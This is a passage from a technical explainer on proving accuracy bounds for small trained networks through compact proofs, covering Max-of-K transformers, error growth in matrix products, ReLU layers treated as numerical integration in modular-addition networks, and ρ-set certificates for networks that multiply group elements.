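Some correlation was also bound to appear. C has to go through every value in a black box, so a certificate with more unexplained dimensions needs more steps almost by definition. The largest drop, from 2³⁰ to 2¹⁴, comes from the split into routes, which doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

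### Networks that fit the interpretation better

A fairer test of whether understanding matters keeps the proof length fixed. Several strategies approximate EQKE with a rank-one matrix that makes attention rise with the size of a number. This approximation is more accurate in networks where the ratio of EQKE's first two singular values is higher. The ratio averages 620, with a standard deviation of 130. If the faithfulness of the approximation matters, networks with a higher ratio should get tighter bounds from the same certificate.

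Gross and colleagues found this pattern in each class of strategy they compared. It was clearest for the strategies that bound the attention error with the √2 rule, where the best-fitting line is

tightness = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44.

A network whose ratio is one standard deviation higher therefore gains about 0.026 in tightness. R² is 0.41, meaning that differences in the ratio account for 41% of the variance in tightness between networks. They fitted the same kind of line in the four larger settings:

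| k | v | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.00020 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.00015 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.000074 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.000098 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.000085 | 0.42 |

The slope is positive in every setting but always smaller than for lists of four. R² is also lower, except with the larger vocabulary.

This is decent evidence that a more faithful simplification gives a tighter bound, but it is less surprising than it may look. The ratio varies mainly because the second singular value varies. Its standard deviation is over 20% of its average, compared with 5% for the first. The penalty under the √2 rule is proportional to the top singular value of the remainder, which is close to this second singular value, so a network with a smaller second singular value gets a smaller penalty by construction. The regression shows that the penalty is large enough to affect the final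 bound, but it doesn't test whether the interpretation was right, because all 151 networks use the same algorithm.

A better test uses a setting where the interpretation can be wrong. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies such a setting: networks that learn group multiplication. Many of the networks for which the certificates failed did not fit the proposed interpretation.

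### Why the pattern reverses when strategies are pooled

Across all the strategies, the relationship reverses, and certificates that use more of what the networks have learned tend to give weaker bounds. The cubic certificate uses almost none of it and reaches 0.953, while the certificate with low-rank QK and direct path uses much more and reaches only 0.610. On their conference slides, Gross and colleagues present it as a puzzle that more structure does not always give a better bound.

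They describe this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend appears within each group of data but reverses when the groups are combined. They explain that using understanding to shorten a proof is a form of compression. Unless the network can be compressed without loss, a shorter description leaves something out, and C must use the worst case for whatever is missing. For example, EQKE's small deviation from rank one does not weaken the bound from a certificate that reads the whole table.

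The paradox is milder than its name suggests, because the two trends involve different quantities. Within a class of strategies, we compare how well one simplification fits different networks, while across classes we compare how much each strategy simplifies. It makes sense that a well-fitting simplification gives a stronger guarantee than a poorly fitting one, and that not simplifying at all gives the strongest guarantee, if there is enough compute.

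Accounting for computation also changes the comparison. The best subcubic bound is about 47 million times higher than the bound from checking lists one at a time with the same number of FLOPs, while the cubic bound is only about 4 million times higher. If 2²⁵ FLOPs are available, the cubic certificate is still the better choice.

Gross and colleagues also see the weak bounds as a sign of gaps in their own understanding, which is a separate explanation from loss through compression. They expect bounds to improve as interpretability does. Better interpretation will help if the networks contain patterns that nobody has found yet, but not if the unexplained part is irregular.

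### Whether short proofs require and provide understanding

In their companion post on the Alignment Forum, Gross and colleagues argue that constructing compact proofs with good bounds "requires and implies mechanistic understanding."

The main evidence that short proofs require understanding is that nobody has found one without it. The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof that covers the OV route, where they also don't know how the weights copy so many tokens. But they designed their strategies around their interpretation and did not search for short proofs that ignore it, so the experiments show only that understanding can help shorten a proof. The cubic certificate also counts against a strong version of the thesis, because it beats brute force by a wide margin while using very little understanding.

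Better mathematics can also produce improvements that one might credit to understanding the network. The row-difference bound is a general inequality that holds for any two matrices, yet it raises the average result with a low-rank direct path from almost zero to 0.633. Gross and colleagues could reply that the inequality gives a useful number only because of a fact about the networks. They point out that once C removes the strongest patterns, any two tokens overlap to a similar degree with each direction in the network's internal vectors. This is a real discovery about the weights, but someone could run the certificate successfully without noticing it.

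The other half of the thesis is that short proofs provide understanding. For this, they suggest running all the strategies on a network and seeing which gives the tightest bound. If the best strategy is to take out an average at every factor of the attention error, for example, the remainders still share a pattern, even after C has removed the strongest patterns.

One can learn only so much this way, because a certificate needs only enough insight to stay within its compute limit. Gross and colleagues note that none of their proofs needed the detailed shape of EQKE's strongest pattern, so one could not expect an automated search for compact proofs to reveal it. They also say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

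Whether an explanation counts as short or simple also depends on the measure. Gibson and colleagues show the code for two certificates in their slides. Brute force takes five lines of Python, while the cubic certificate takes several pages. The cubic proof counts as shorter only because its program does less work when it runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations, though Jaburi also contributed to one of the proofs by Gross and colleagues. The philosophical study lists several kinds of simplicity, including the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and brute force would do very well by that measure. Proof length measures how much checking an explanation saves, which may be what matters for a guarantee, but it isn't the only reasonable measure of understanding.

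### How errors grow in a product of matrices

The bounds fall most sharply when C stops multiplying matrices and instead limits their product using the separate factors. The clearest case is the attention error, the product of the four small remainders left after C removes the strongest patterns from EQKE's factors. C must bound how much two entries in the same row of this product can differ.

For example, multiplying four copies of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives 4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, because many positive and negative terms cancel. If we know only the sizes of the entries and not their signs, we have to allow for 8 in every position. With six copies, the largest entry is 8 but the limit is 32. With ten copies, they are 32 and 512. Each limit is correct given what we know, but the limits get looser as more copies are multiplied because they assume that no terms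 cancel.

Gross and colleagues calculated several limits for the product of remainders in the network they studied most closely. The last column gives each limit in steps of attention. One step is the average change in score when the attended number goes up by 1, which is about 1.22 in this network after division by √d.

| Method | Limit on the difference within a row | In steps of attention |
|---|---|---|
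| Exact calculation on the full product | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Twice the largest entry of the full product | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Row-difference bound on a partial product | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| √2 rule on the full product | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| √2 rule on the four factors separately | 43 | 6 |
| Row-difference bound, factor by factor | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four factors | 2,732 | about 400 |

The second method works because two entries can't differ by more than twice the size of the largest one. The method is nearly exact, but it saves no computation because C would have to multiply out the product to find the largest entry. The Frobenius norm in the last row is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Computing it takes only one pass through a matrix, and it is never smaller than the top singular value. Gross and colleagues know of no better limit on the top singular value that C can always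 verify in less time than a full SVD takes.

With a limit of 97, C has to treat a filler as up to 14 numbers closer to the maximum than it is. Gross and colleagues say that multiplying the worst cases in this way leads to a trivial bound on performance, but their quadratic QK certificate, which bounds the error factor by factor, does somewhat better, reaching 0.316. Its equivalent gap is 17, compared with 7 for low-rank QK, so it loses about as much as one would expect from the table.

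We can estimate where the factor of roughly 50 between 1.85 and 97 comes from by counting terms. With a width of 32, each entry of the product is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. If their signs are random, the sum is typically about √32,768 ≈ 181 times as large as one term. If all the signs agree, it is 32,768 times as large, so the worst case is about 181 times the typical one. Multiplying out part of the product computes most of the cancellation exactly and leaves a single sum of 32 terms, where the worst case is only about 6 times the typical one. The measured inflation is lower, about 52 without this step and 3 with it, partly because 1.85 is the largest of many differences, not a typical one.

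By the same estimate, four such matrices of width 768, as in GPT-2 small, would inflate the bound by a factor of about 21,000. Factor-by-factor bounds therefore become much worse as networks get wider, even if the real errors remain harmless.

### Noise that may have no short explanation

The entries of the four remainders roughly follow a normal distribution, and SVD finds little structure in them. To test whether the remainders behave like noise when multiplied, Gross and colleagues replaced the entries with random values from the same distribution. In 100 trials, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The actual remainders give 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so they aren't completely random.

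They suspect that this comes from the training data. The errors are larger for larger numbers, but a list with a large maximum also tends to have a larger gap between its two largest numbers, so noise matters less there. Both figures are tiny compared with 97. The remainders are far from lining up in the worst possible way, but C can't confirm this without doing most of the multiplication.

Gross and colleagues conjecture that this is often unavoidable. There may be no short, human-understandable explanation of why small errors don't build up from one matrix to the next or across the layers of a deeper network. A proof can make use of a pattern, but it is hard to prove that no pattern exists without checking everything. If they are right, even an excellent interpretation of a network's main algorithm would leave an error term that is harmless in practice but takes a lot of computation to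 bound.

Their own later observations count somewhat against this. In a comment under the companion post, they report very preliminary results from networks that learned modular addition. Replacing the supposed noise with random values made the results worse in much the same way as the proofs did, with a steep drop for the parts that the shortest proofs treat as noise. If these parts had been noise, replacing them should have done little harm. So the weak bounds may often come from real structure that the interpretation missed, and only in a narrow range of cases from real noise that C can't prove harmless.

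### Changing the network or relaxing the guarantee

Gross and colleagues name three remedies. One is to fine-tune the network so that it follows its explanation more closely and the noise shrinks. This could be very effective for products, because the errors multiply. Halving all four remainders would cut the factor-by-factor limit 16-fold, from 97 to about 6. The guarantee would still be certain, but it would apply only to the fine-tuned network, and the extra training might lower the network's true accuracy.

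In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) report encouraging progress on a related problem, certifying a limit on how far a more interpretable stand-in can differ from GPT-2's internal values. They lowered this limit by about 90% by training the stand-in with the verifier in mind. The limit covers only small regions around given inputs, and they did not retrain GPT-2 itself.

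The other two remedies are sampling, which could bound the noise with high probability, and heuristic arguments, which estimate its typical effect. Both would avoid assuming that all the errors reinforce each other, but the result would no longer be certain.

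## Bounding a nonlinear layer: networks that add numbers modulo p

Most transformers have nonlinear layers, which the precomputed tables of the Max-of-K certificates can't handle. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers with one such layer. They found a formula for the main part of what the layer computes and proved a limit on the formula's error, but they did not prove a guarantee of the network's accuracy.

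The layer consists of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum x of its inputs, computes ReLU(x), which is the larger of x and 0, and passes the result to the logits through a second set of weights.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Adding a and b modulo p means taking the remainder of a + b after division by p. The networks use p = 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

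Yip and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers with a width of d = 128 and N = 512 neurons. They fixed the attention so that both numbers always get the same weight, so the QK route has no effect. Brute force is easy here because there are only 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers. Training continued until the networks answered every pair correctly.

The networks use the "pizza" algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues discovered and named in 2023. It places each number a on a circle at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πn/59 and n is a whole number called the frequency. On a clock face, with 30° per hour, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The midpoint between them lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock, the sum of 9 and 5 modulo 12.

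In general, the midpoint is

cos(ω(a−b)/2) × (cos(ω(a+b)/2), sin(ω(a+b)/2)).

The first factor can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the circle, but doubling the angle removes the difference because two half-turns make a full turn. Each possible answer c then gets the score

|cos(ω(a−b)/2)| × cos(ω(a+b−c)),

which is highest when c is the right answer.

The method works badly when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and all the scores are close to zero. Most networks use three to five frequencies at once, and numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at the others. Using several frequencies also helps to separate the answers. With one frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 99.4% as high as the right one. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely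 uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If these had equal weight and every midpoint were at full distance from the centre, the right answer would score 4 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 1.89.

### What it costs to check the layer

Attention computes the midpoint, so the ReLU layer has to do the doubling. Zhong and colleagues ran the layer on every pair and confirmed that it does.

Because the attention is fixed, each neuron's input is the sum of two numbers, one that depends on a and one that depends on b. C can't apply ReLU to the two numbers separately and add the results, since ReLU(3 − 2) is 1 but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. Without some explanation of what the layer computes, C has to evaluate every neuron on every pair, which takes about 1.8 million evaluations. Including the matrix multiplications before and after the layer, Yip and colleagues count O(p²·N·d) steps, or about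 228 million at these sizes. They aimed for O(N·d + p²), which amounts to one pass through the layer's weights plus one step per pair.

Part of the problem is easy, because

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

The first half is linear, so a and b contribute separately to the logits, and one 59 × 59 table gives both contributions. Computing the table takes p²N steps, or 1.8 million, which is more than the target but far less than brute force. The absolute-value half still depends on a and b together.

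### Turning the neurons into an integral

Individual neurons look arbitrary. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, a poster by Yip, Agrawal and Gross on an earlier version of the work, shows the raw weights of a few dozen neurons, with no visible pattern.

Writing the weights as sums of cosines reveals the pattern. For most neurons in the closely studied network, a single frequency accounts for over 96% of the variance in the neuron's input, and a single frequency, almost always the same one, accounts for over 98% of the variance in its output weights. Each cosine also has a phase, the angle by which it is shifted. If a neuron's input has phase φ, its output weights have a phase of almost exactly 2φ. Neurons that share a frequency have phases all around the circle.

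Write s for ω(a+b)/2 and t for ωc. Leaving out the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is the same for all neurons of one frequency, neuron i adds

wᵢ × ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)) × cos(t + 2φᵢ)

to the logit of answer c, where wᵢ is the neuron's overall strength. With many neurons whose phases cover the circle, this sum approximates the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ, for φ from −π to π.

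To work out the integral, substitute u = s + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2u − (2s − t)), which equals

cos(2u) cos(2s − t) + sin(2u) sin(2s − t).

The sine term contributes nothing, because ReLU(cos u) is the same for u and −u while sin(2u) changes sign. ReLU(cos u) is zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2, so what remains is cos(2s − t) times

∫ cos(u) cos(2u) du = ½ ∫ (cos(u) + cos(3u)) du = ½ (2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

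The integral is therefore (2/3) cos(2s − t), or (2/3) cos(ω(a+b−c)). Multiplying this by the midpoint's distance from the centre gives the score in the pizza algorithm. If the midpoint is on the opposite side of the circle, the cosine inside the ReLU changes sign, but the integral stays the same because shifting φ by a half-turn undoes the change.

No single neuron doubles an angle. The doubling comes from the sum, because the output phases are twice the input phases.

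### Bounding the error of the sum

Quadrature means approximating an integral with a finite sum. Here each neuron corresponds to a rectangle with width wᵢ and height equal to the curve's value at φᵢ. C sorts the neurons by phase, scales the widths so that they add up to 2π, and lays the rectangles side by side.

The slope of the curve is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are. At a point x inside rectangle i, the curve therefore differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2|x − φᵢ|. If the rectangle runs from l to r and φᵢ lies between them, adding up these differences gives an error of at most

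(φᵢ − l)² + (r − φᵢ)².

If φᵢ lies outside the rectangle, the limit is the difference between the two squares instead of their sum. (Yip and colleagues print these two cases the wrong way round, presumably by mistake, but their reported limits would change if the code had the same error.) C adds up the limits for all the rectangles and allows for output phases that aren't exactly 2φ.

For example, when a + b = 0 and c = 0, the true integral is 2/3, or about 0.667. With six neurons and evenly spaced phases starting at 0, the phases are multiples of 60°. The curve has height 1 at 0°, −0.25 at 60° and −60°, and 0 at the other three phases. The heights add up to 0.5, and multiplying by the width of 2π/6 gives 0.524.

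| Neurons | Sum | Actual error | Proved limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.524 | 0.143 | 3.29 |
| 12 | 0.715 | 0.049 | 1.64 |
| 24 | 0.678 | 0.012 | 0.82 |

For n evenly spaced neurons, the error bound is 2π²/n. Even with 24 neurons, the bound is larger than the integral, although the sum is off by less than 2%. The bound is calculated as if every rectangle's error had the same sign, but the curve is above the rectangles in some places and below them in others, so most of the error cancels.

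The limit doesn't depend on a, b or c, so C computes it once, in a single pass over the neurons, and it holds for every pair and every answer. Yip and colleagues give the running time of this step as O(N + p), which is less than the time it takes to read all the weights. While the Max-of-K certificates save work by treating many inputs together, this one treats many neurons together, so C doesn't have to work out which neurons are active on which pair.

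### Proved limits and actual errors

Yip and colleagues apply the limit only to the absolute-value half of ReLU, because the linear half has an integral of zero and C can compute it exactly. For the absolute value alone, the integral is (4/3) cos(ω(a+b−c)). They divide the errors by the integral's average size over all inputs, which is 0.85. Ignoring the neurons and guessing zero would then give an error of 1, so a limit of 1 or more on the error is vacuous.

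| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved limit | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The proved limits are 10 to 16 times the actual errors. They would be even higher without a trick that works only for the absolute value, whose curve repeats every half-turn. This lets C fold all the phases into half the circle and use rectangles half as wide.

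For the whole ReLU function, the best error bounds are 0.55, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.34, while the average size of the integral is 0.42. The bound of 0.55, for frequency 12, is vacuous because it exceeds that average, and the other three are barely useful because they are not much smaller than it.

The missing cancellation and the uneven spacing of the phases both make the limits larger. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is about as irregular as random phases would be. The mean gap implies about 116 neurons. If these neurons' phases were evenly spaced, the limit before folding and before the allowance for output phases would be 0.17 instead of 0.59.

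The pattern does not hold in every network. In 100 of the 151 networks, all the neurons have matching input and output frequencies, and another 27 have fewer than ten neurons that don't match. The 100 networks have 358 frequencies between them, and for 295 of these (82%) the actual errors are all below 0.1. The proved limits for those 295 have a median of 0.40, and 99% of them are below 0.85, the integral's average size. These are good results, but Yip and colleagues used brute force to choose which cases to include, and they don't report limits for the other 51 networks.

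### What an accuracy guarantee would still need

Yip and colleagues note that the limit covers only the main frequency of each neuron. It also leaves out the constants that the layer adds before applying ReLU and whatever reaches the logits without passing through the layer. That last part usually accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the logits, but a proof has to allow for its worst case. C must also check that the network's weights follow the cosines, and nobody has yet written a check that does this in fewer than p × N steps.

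One of the omitted parts matters for how the networks work. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described a "clock" algorithm, whose scores don't depend on the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Yip and colleagues found that clock scores fit the logits of their network, which was supposed to be a pizza network, better than pizza scores do, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86. For the absolute-value half alone, pizza scores fit better, with an R² of 0.99 compared with 0.85.

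They trace the discrepancy to a weaker second frequency in each neuron, which is usually twice the main one. Its contribution is proportional to

−cos(ω(a−b)) × cos(ω(a+b−c)).

When the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(ω(a−b)) is close to −1, so this term favours the right answer where the pizza algorithm is weak. Much of the correction goes through the linear half of ReLU, so a future certificate could calculate that part exactly from the 59 × 59 table.

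It is hard to tell how close the existing limits are to certifying any answers. For the easiest pairs, where a = b and the midpoint is at full distance from the centre, the right answer leads the closest wrong one by about 2.8 if the four frequencies have equal weight. This is in units where each integral peaks at 4/3, and the four limits add up to 1.86. If C applies them to each logit separately, it has to allow for an error of 3.7, which is more than the lead, so it can't certify the pair. C could instead bound the difference between the two logits, because the difference of two cosines of the same frequency is itself a cosine. The allowance for the closest wrong answer then falls to about 1.8, which is less than the lead. Certifying some pairs therefore looks feasible if the omitted parts turn out to be small.

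The larger obstacle is the human work. Yip and colleagues describe their approach as highly labour-intensive and say it needs automated tools before it can be practical. The integral identity also applies only to this task, although replacing many neurons with an integral might work for other layers whose neurons can be arranged along a smooth curve.

### Later work on modular addition

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled phases and even coverage of the circle in a simpler network with 512 neurons and p = 23. When they replaced ReLU with |x| or x² after training, the network still answered everything correctly, but with x or x³ its accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing. This confirms that the absolute-value half of ReLU is the essential part.

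For x² they proved an exact result, with no quadrature error to bound. If all frequencies are equally represented and the phases cancel when multiplied by 2 and by 4, the neurons' sum has a peak at the right answer and two false peaks half as high, at 2a and 2b. Trained networks meet these conditions only approximately, so this is not a certificate either, but it suggests a way to use the cancellation that Yip and colleagues could not compute efficiently. The function |cos u| is a sum of cosines whose sizes shrink in proportion to 1/3, 1/15, 1/35 and so on. C could measure how well the phases cancel for the first 20 of these and assume the worst for the rest, which can add at most 0.1 to the error. This would still take no evaluations on input pairs and might give a much tighter limit.

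Other results concern designed networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with cosine weights and random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. This supports the integral account but guarantees nothing about a particular network with 512 neurons. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives an explicit ReLU construction with 36p neurons, in which groups of eight approximate a square to within 1/49. Its error is small and known in advance because the designers chose the weights, whereas a certificate for a trained network has to work with whatever weights training produced.

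Networks trained differently may also need a different integral. According to *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), the input weights of some ReLU networks resemble square waves more than cosines. A square wave has 81% of its variance at its main frequency, so the other 19% would count as error in a certificate built on cosines.

Researchers also disagree about whether clock and pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, and the mixed logits that Yip and colleagues observed fit this view. For a certificate, the size of the remainder matters more than the algorithm's name, because two descriptions of the same algorithm can leave different amounts for C to bound.

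Similar structure appears in language models not trained specifically on modular addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, adds ordinary numbers with a version of the clock algorithm. The evidence comes from experiments on the model's internal values, and no one has proved a bound on how closely GPT-J follows the algorithm.

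## Comparing rival explanations: networks that multiply group elements

In 2023, two teams analyzed the same kind of small network and disagreed about how it worked. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross proposed a third account and used certificates to compare explanations. They reasoned that a more complete explanation should allow a higher bound for the same amount of computation.

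### Permutations and the network

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the same set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo p form a group under addition. The permutations of a row of items, which are all the ways to rearrange them, also form a group.

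The product xy of two permutations means doing y first and then x. With three items, let x swap the items in places 1 and 2, and let y swap the items in places 2 and 3. Then xy moves the item in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3 and the one in place 3 to place 1. The product yx moves them around in the opposite direction, so the order of multiplication matters.

The main test case is S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five items. The network receives x and y and has to output xy, so there are 120² = 14,400 possible inputs. It has no attention, only a hidden layer of N = 128 neurons:

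logit of z = bias(z) + u₁(z) ReLU(l₁(x) + r₁(y)) + … + u_N(z) ReLU(l_N(x) + r_N(y))

Each neuron therefore consists of three lists of 120 numbers: l for the left input, r for the right input and u for the possible answers.

### Two explanations of the same neurons

A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each element x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). For S₅, one choice is the 5 × 5 matrix that rearranges a list of five numbers in the same way as x rearranges five items. Rearranging a list of five equal numbers doesn't change it, so we can set those lists aside and keep only the lists that sum to zero. This leaves the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. It is irreducible, meaning that it doesn't split into smaller representations. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, including the sign representation, which is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps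 and −1 for the others.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network multiplies such matrices. On their account, l and r contain the entries of ρ(x) and ρ(y), the ReLU layer computes the product ρ(xy), and the logit of z is the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z)⁻¹, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is highest when this matrix is the identity, which happens when z = xy. For the standard representation, the trace equals the number of items that z and xy move to the same place, minus 1. It is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for a wrong one, because two different permutations of five items agree on at most three of them.

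In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, 119 neurons used the standard representation, seven used the sign representation and two were always off. The traces of these two representations explained 85% of the variance in the logits, and removing the other 15% did not change the loss. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to ρ(xy) in the standard representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

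Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found instead that for nearly every neuron, l and r are almost constant on each coset of some subgroup. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations of five items that leave the item in place 5 where it is. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same element gives a coset, such as the 24 that move the item in place 5 to place 1.

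One example is a neuron that detects when xy does not move the item in place 5 to place 1. Let q be the place to which y moves that item, and let p be the place from which x moves an item to place 1. The product moves the item from 5 to 1 exactly when p = q. The neuron's l is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for p = 1 to 5, and its r has the same values for q with the signs reversed, so l + r is zero exactly when p = q. If the neuron is active, the network can lower the logits of all 24 answers that move the item from 5 to 1. The ReLU also outputs zero when l + r is negative, so a second neuron with reversed signs has to cover those cases. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a destination, and together they identify the product.

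Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the ReLU layer multiplies matrices, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They attribute the match with the trace to the network counting the cosets that z and xy share. For cosets like the one in the example, this count is the number of items that z and xy move to the same place, which equals the trace plus 1. The fit to the logits therefore can't settle the dispute.

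### Vectors that the group permutes

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons fit together. The standard representation of S₅ comes with five evenly spaced vectors b₁ to b₅ in four dimensions, and each matrix ρ(x) moves them onto one another exactly as x moves five items. They call such a collection a ρ-set. A neuron belongs to a pair of these vectors, bᵢ and bⱼ, and up to scaling its three lists are

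l(x) = bᵢ · ρ(x)a

r(y) = −a · ρ(y)bⱼ

u(z) = −bᵢ · ρ(z)bⱼ

where a is a vector that all the neurons of this representation share.

For S₅, a amounts to five numbers that sum to zero. The formula for l gives the number at place p, and the formula for r gives the negative of the number at place q. In the example by Stander and colleagues, a is (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), i is 1 and j is 5. The output weight u(z) is −4/5 if z moves the item in place j to place i, and 1/5 otherwise.

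With a neuron for each of the 25 pairs, the right answer is never penalised, because every neuron that would lower its logit is inactive. Its score is a fifth of the total activity, or 8 for this choice of a. A wrong answer that differs by one swap scores 6, 4, 2 or 0, depending on which places are swapped. The trace is 2 for all of these wrong answers. This difference may account for part of the 15% of variance that Chughtai and colleagues could not explain.

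The scores depend only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, a property called bi-equivariance. In the example, the right answer therefore scores exactly 2 higher than the next best on all 14,400 inputs.

For a single list of weights, the new account adds nothing to the two old ones combined. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proved that a function built from one irreducible representation and constant on the cosets of a subgroup must have the form above. Their account adds the relationship between l, r and u; the shared vector a; and the claim that all the pairs are present with equal total strength (several neurons can share a pair).

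This also helps explain why the networks in the earlier work learned the standard representation much more often than another one with 4 × 4 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with smaller matrices, but these two have matrices of the same size. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other representation needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. The six-dimensional representation, which none of 50 networks learned, needs 20 vectors and 400 neurons, more than three times as many as each network has.

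### From explanation to certificate

In this study, C receives the weights, the group and a string containing the proposed interpretation of each neuron. The bound must be sound whatever the string contains. Otherwise, anyone could get a perfect bound by writing in the string that the accuracy is 100%. The running time doesn't include finding the string, just as it didn't include finding the gaps in the Max-of-K certificates.

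C uses the string to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it then computes the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealised network, and a limit on how much smaller that margin can be in the real network. If the margin exceeds this limit, the real network must also be right. With an idealised margin of 2, for example, C certifies an input if the right answer's logit is 0.3 lower in the real network and no wrong answer's is more than 0.9 higher, because the margin shrinks by at most 1.2.

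For the ρ-set certificate, the string assigns each neuron a representation, the vectors a, bᵢ and bⱼ, and a strength. C checks that the group permutes the vectors, that a is the same for all neurons in a circuit, and that the pairs have equal strength. If these checks pass, the idealised network is bi-equivariant, so C can find its margin for all inputs by running it on one input.

The coset certificate takes as input a subgroup and a shared coset for each neuron. C builds the idealised network mainly by averaging l and r over each coset. Since the explanation doesn't specify how active the neurons are when the product lies outside their shared coset, C uses the lowest total activity that occurs. The explanation also omits the bias, which is large in practice. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues therefore trained separate networks without a bias for this certificate, so that this omission alone would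 not make it fail.

Both certificates bound the remaining error the same way. An error in the output weights changes a logit by the sum over neurons of weight error times activity. This sum is at most the length of the weight-error vector times the length of the activity vector. C finds the longest weight-error vector once, so each input requires only the length of its activity vector. The bound also includes a similar term for errors in the activities, plus the largest error in the bias. It is pessimistic because it assumes the errors line up in the worst way across all neurons.

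Brute force takes O(N·|G|³) steps, where |G| is the number of group elements, because it computes |G| logits from N neurons for each of |G|² inputs. The two certificates take O(N·|G|²) steps because they still run the hidden layer on every input, but without computing all the logits. The cubic Max-of-K certificate, by contrast, does not go through the inputs one at a time.

### Results for three groups

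Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, each on 40% of the possible inputs. The average results were:

| Certificate | Growth in steps | Bound on accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | N·\|G\|³ | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets | N·\|G\|² | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets | N·\|G\|² | 0% | – |

The ρ-set certificate is only about three times as fast as brute force, even though |G| is 120. The certificate makes several passes over the weights, while brute force consists of a few matrix multiplications, which ordinary software does very efficiently. The speedup should grow for larger groups.

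The average bound of 50.4% is misleading because hardly any network has a bound near it. About half the bounds are close to 100% and the other half are 0%, with 45 of the 100 networks at 95% or above. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not work as the ρ-set account describes. In some, *a* differed between neurons. In others, some of the pairs were missing, and the network may have been approximating the full sum with something like the integral in the networks for modular addition.

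By these criteria, 55 of the 100 networks fit the account. Their bounds average 91.7%, which is enough to explain the whole overall average, so the bounds for the other 45 must be practically zero. About ten of the 55 have a bound below 95%.

They also tested S₄, the 24 permutations of four items, and A₅, the 60 even permutations of five items. The certificate gave useful bounds for some networks with each group, but 48% of the S₄ networks and 78% of the A₅ networks did not fit the explanation. Pairs were missing more often than with S₅. One of the ρ-sets found in the A₅ networks consists of the 12 corners of an icosahedron, so a complete circuit needs 144 neurons instead of 25. Doubling the hidden layer to 256 neurons made no significant difference.

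There is no separate result for the representation account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues report getting no useful bounds from the earlier explanations, but the only certificate they describe for one of them is based on cosets. The representation account would be hard to convert into a certificate because it treats the ReLU layer as a black box. It doesn't explain how the layer multiplies matrices, so there is no obvious way for C to build an idealised network whose margin takes little computation to find.

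### What a loose bound can mean

The ρ-set and coset certificates have the same growth rate and use the same limit on the remaining error, so they can be compared fairly directly. In one network that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues plotted, the ρ-set certificate gave a bound of 100% and the coset certificate gave 0%. The coset certificate found positive margins, but the error limit was larger than the margin on every input.

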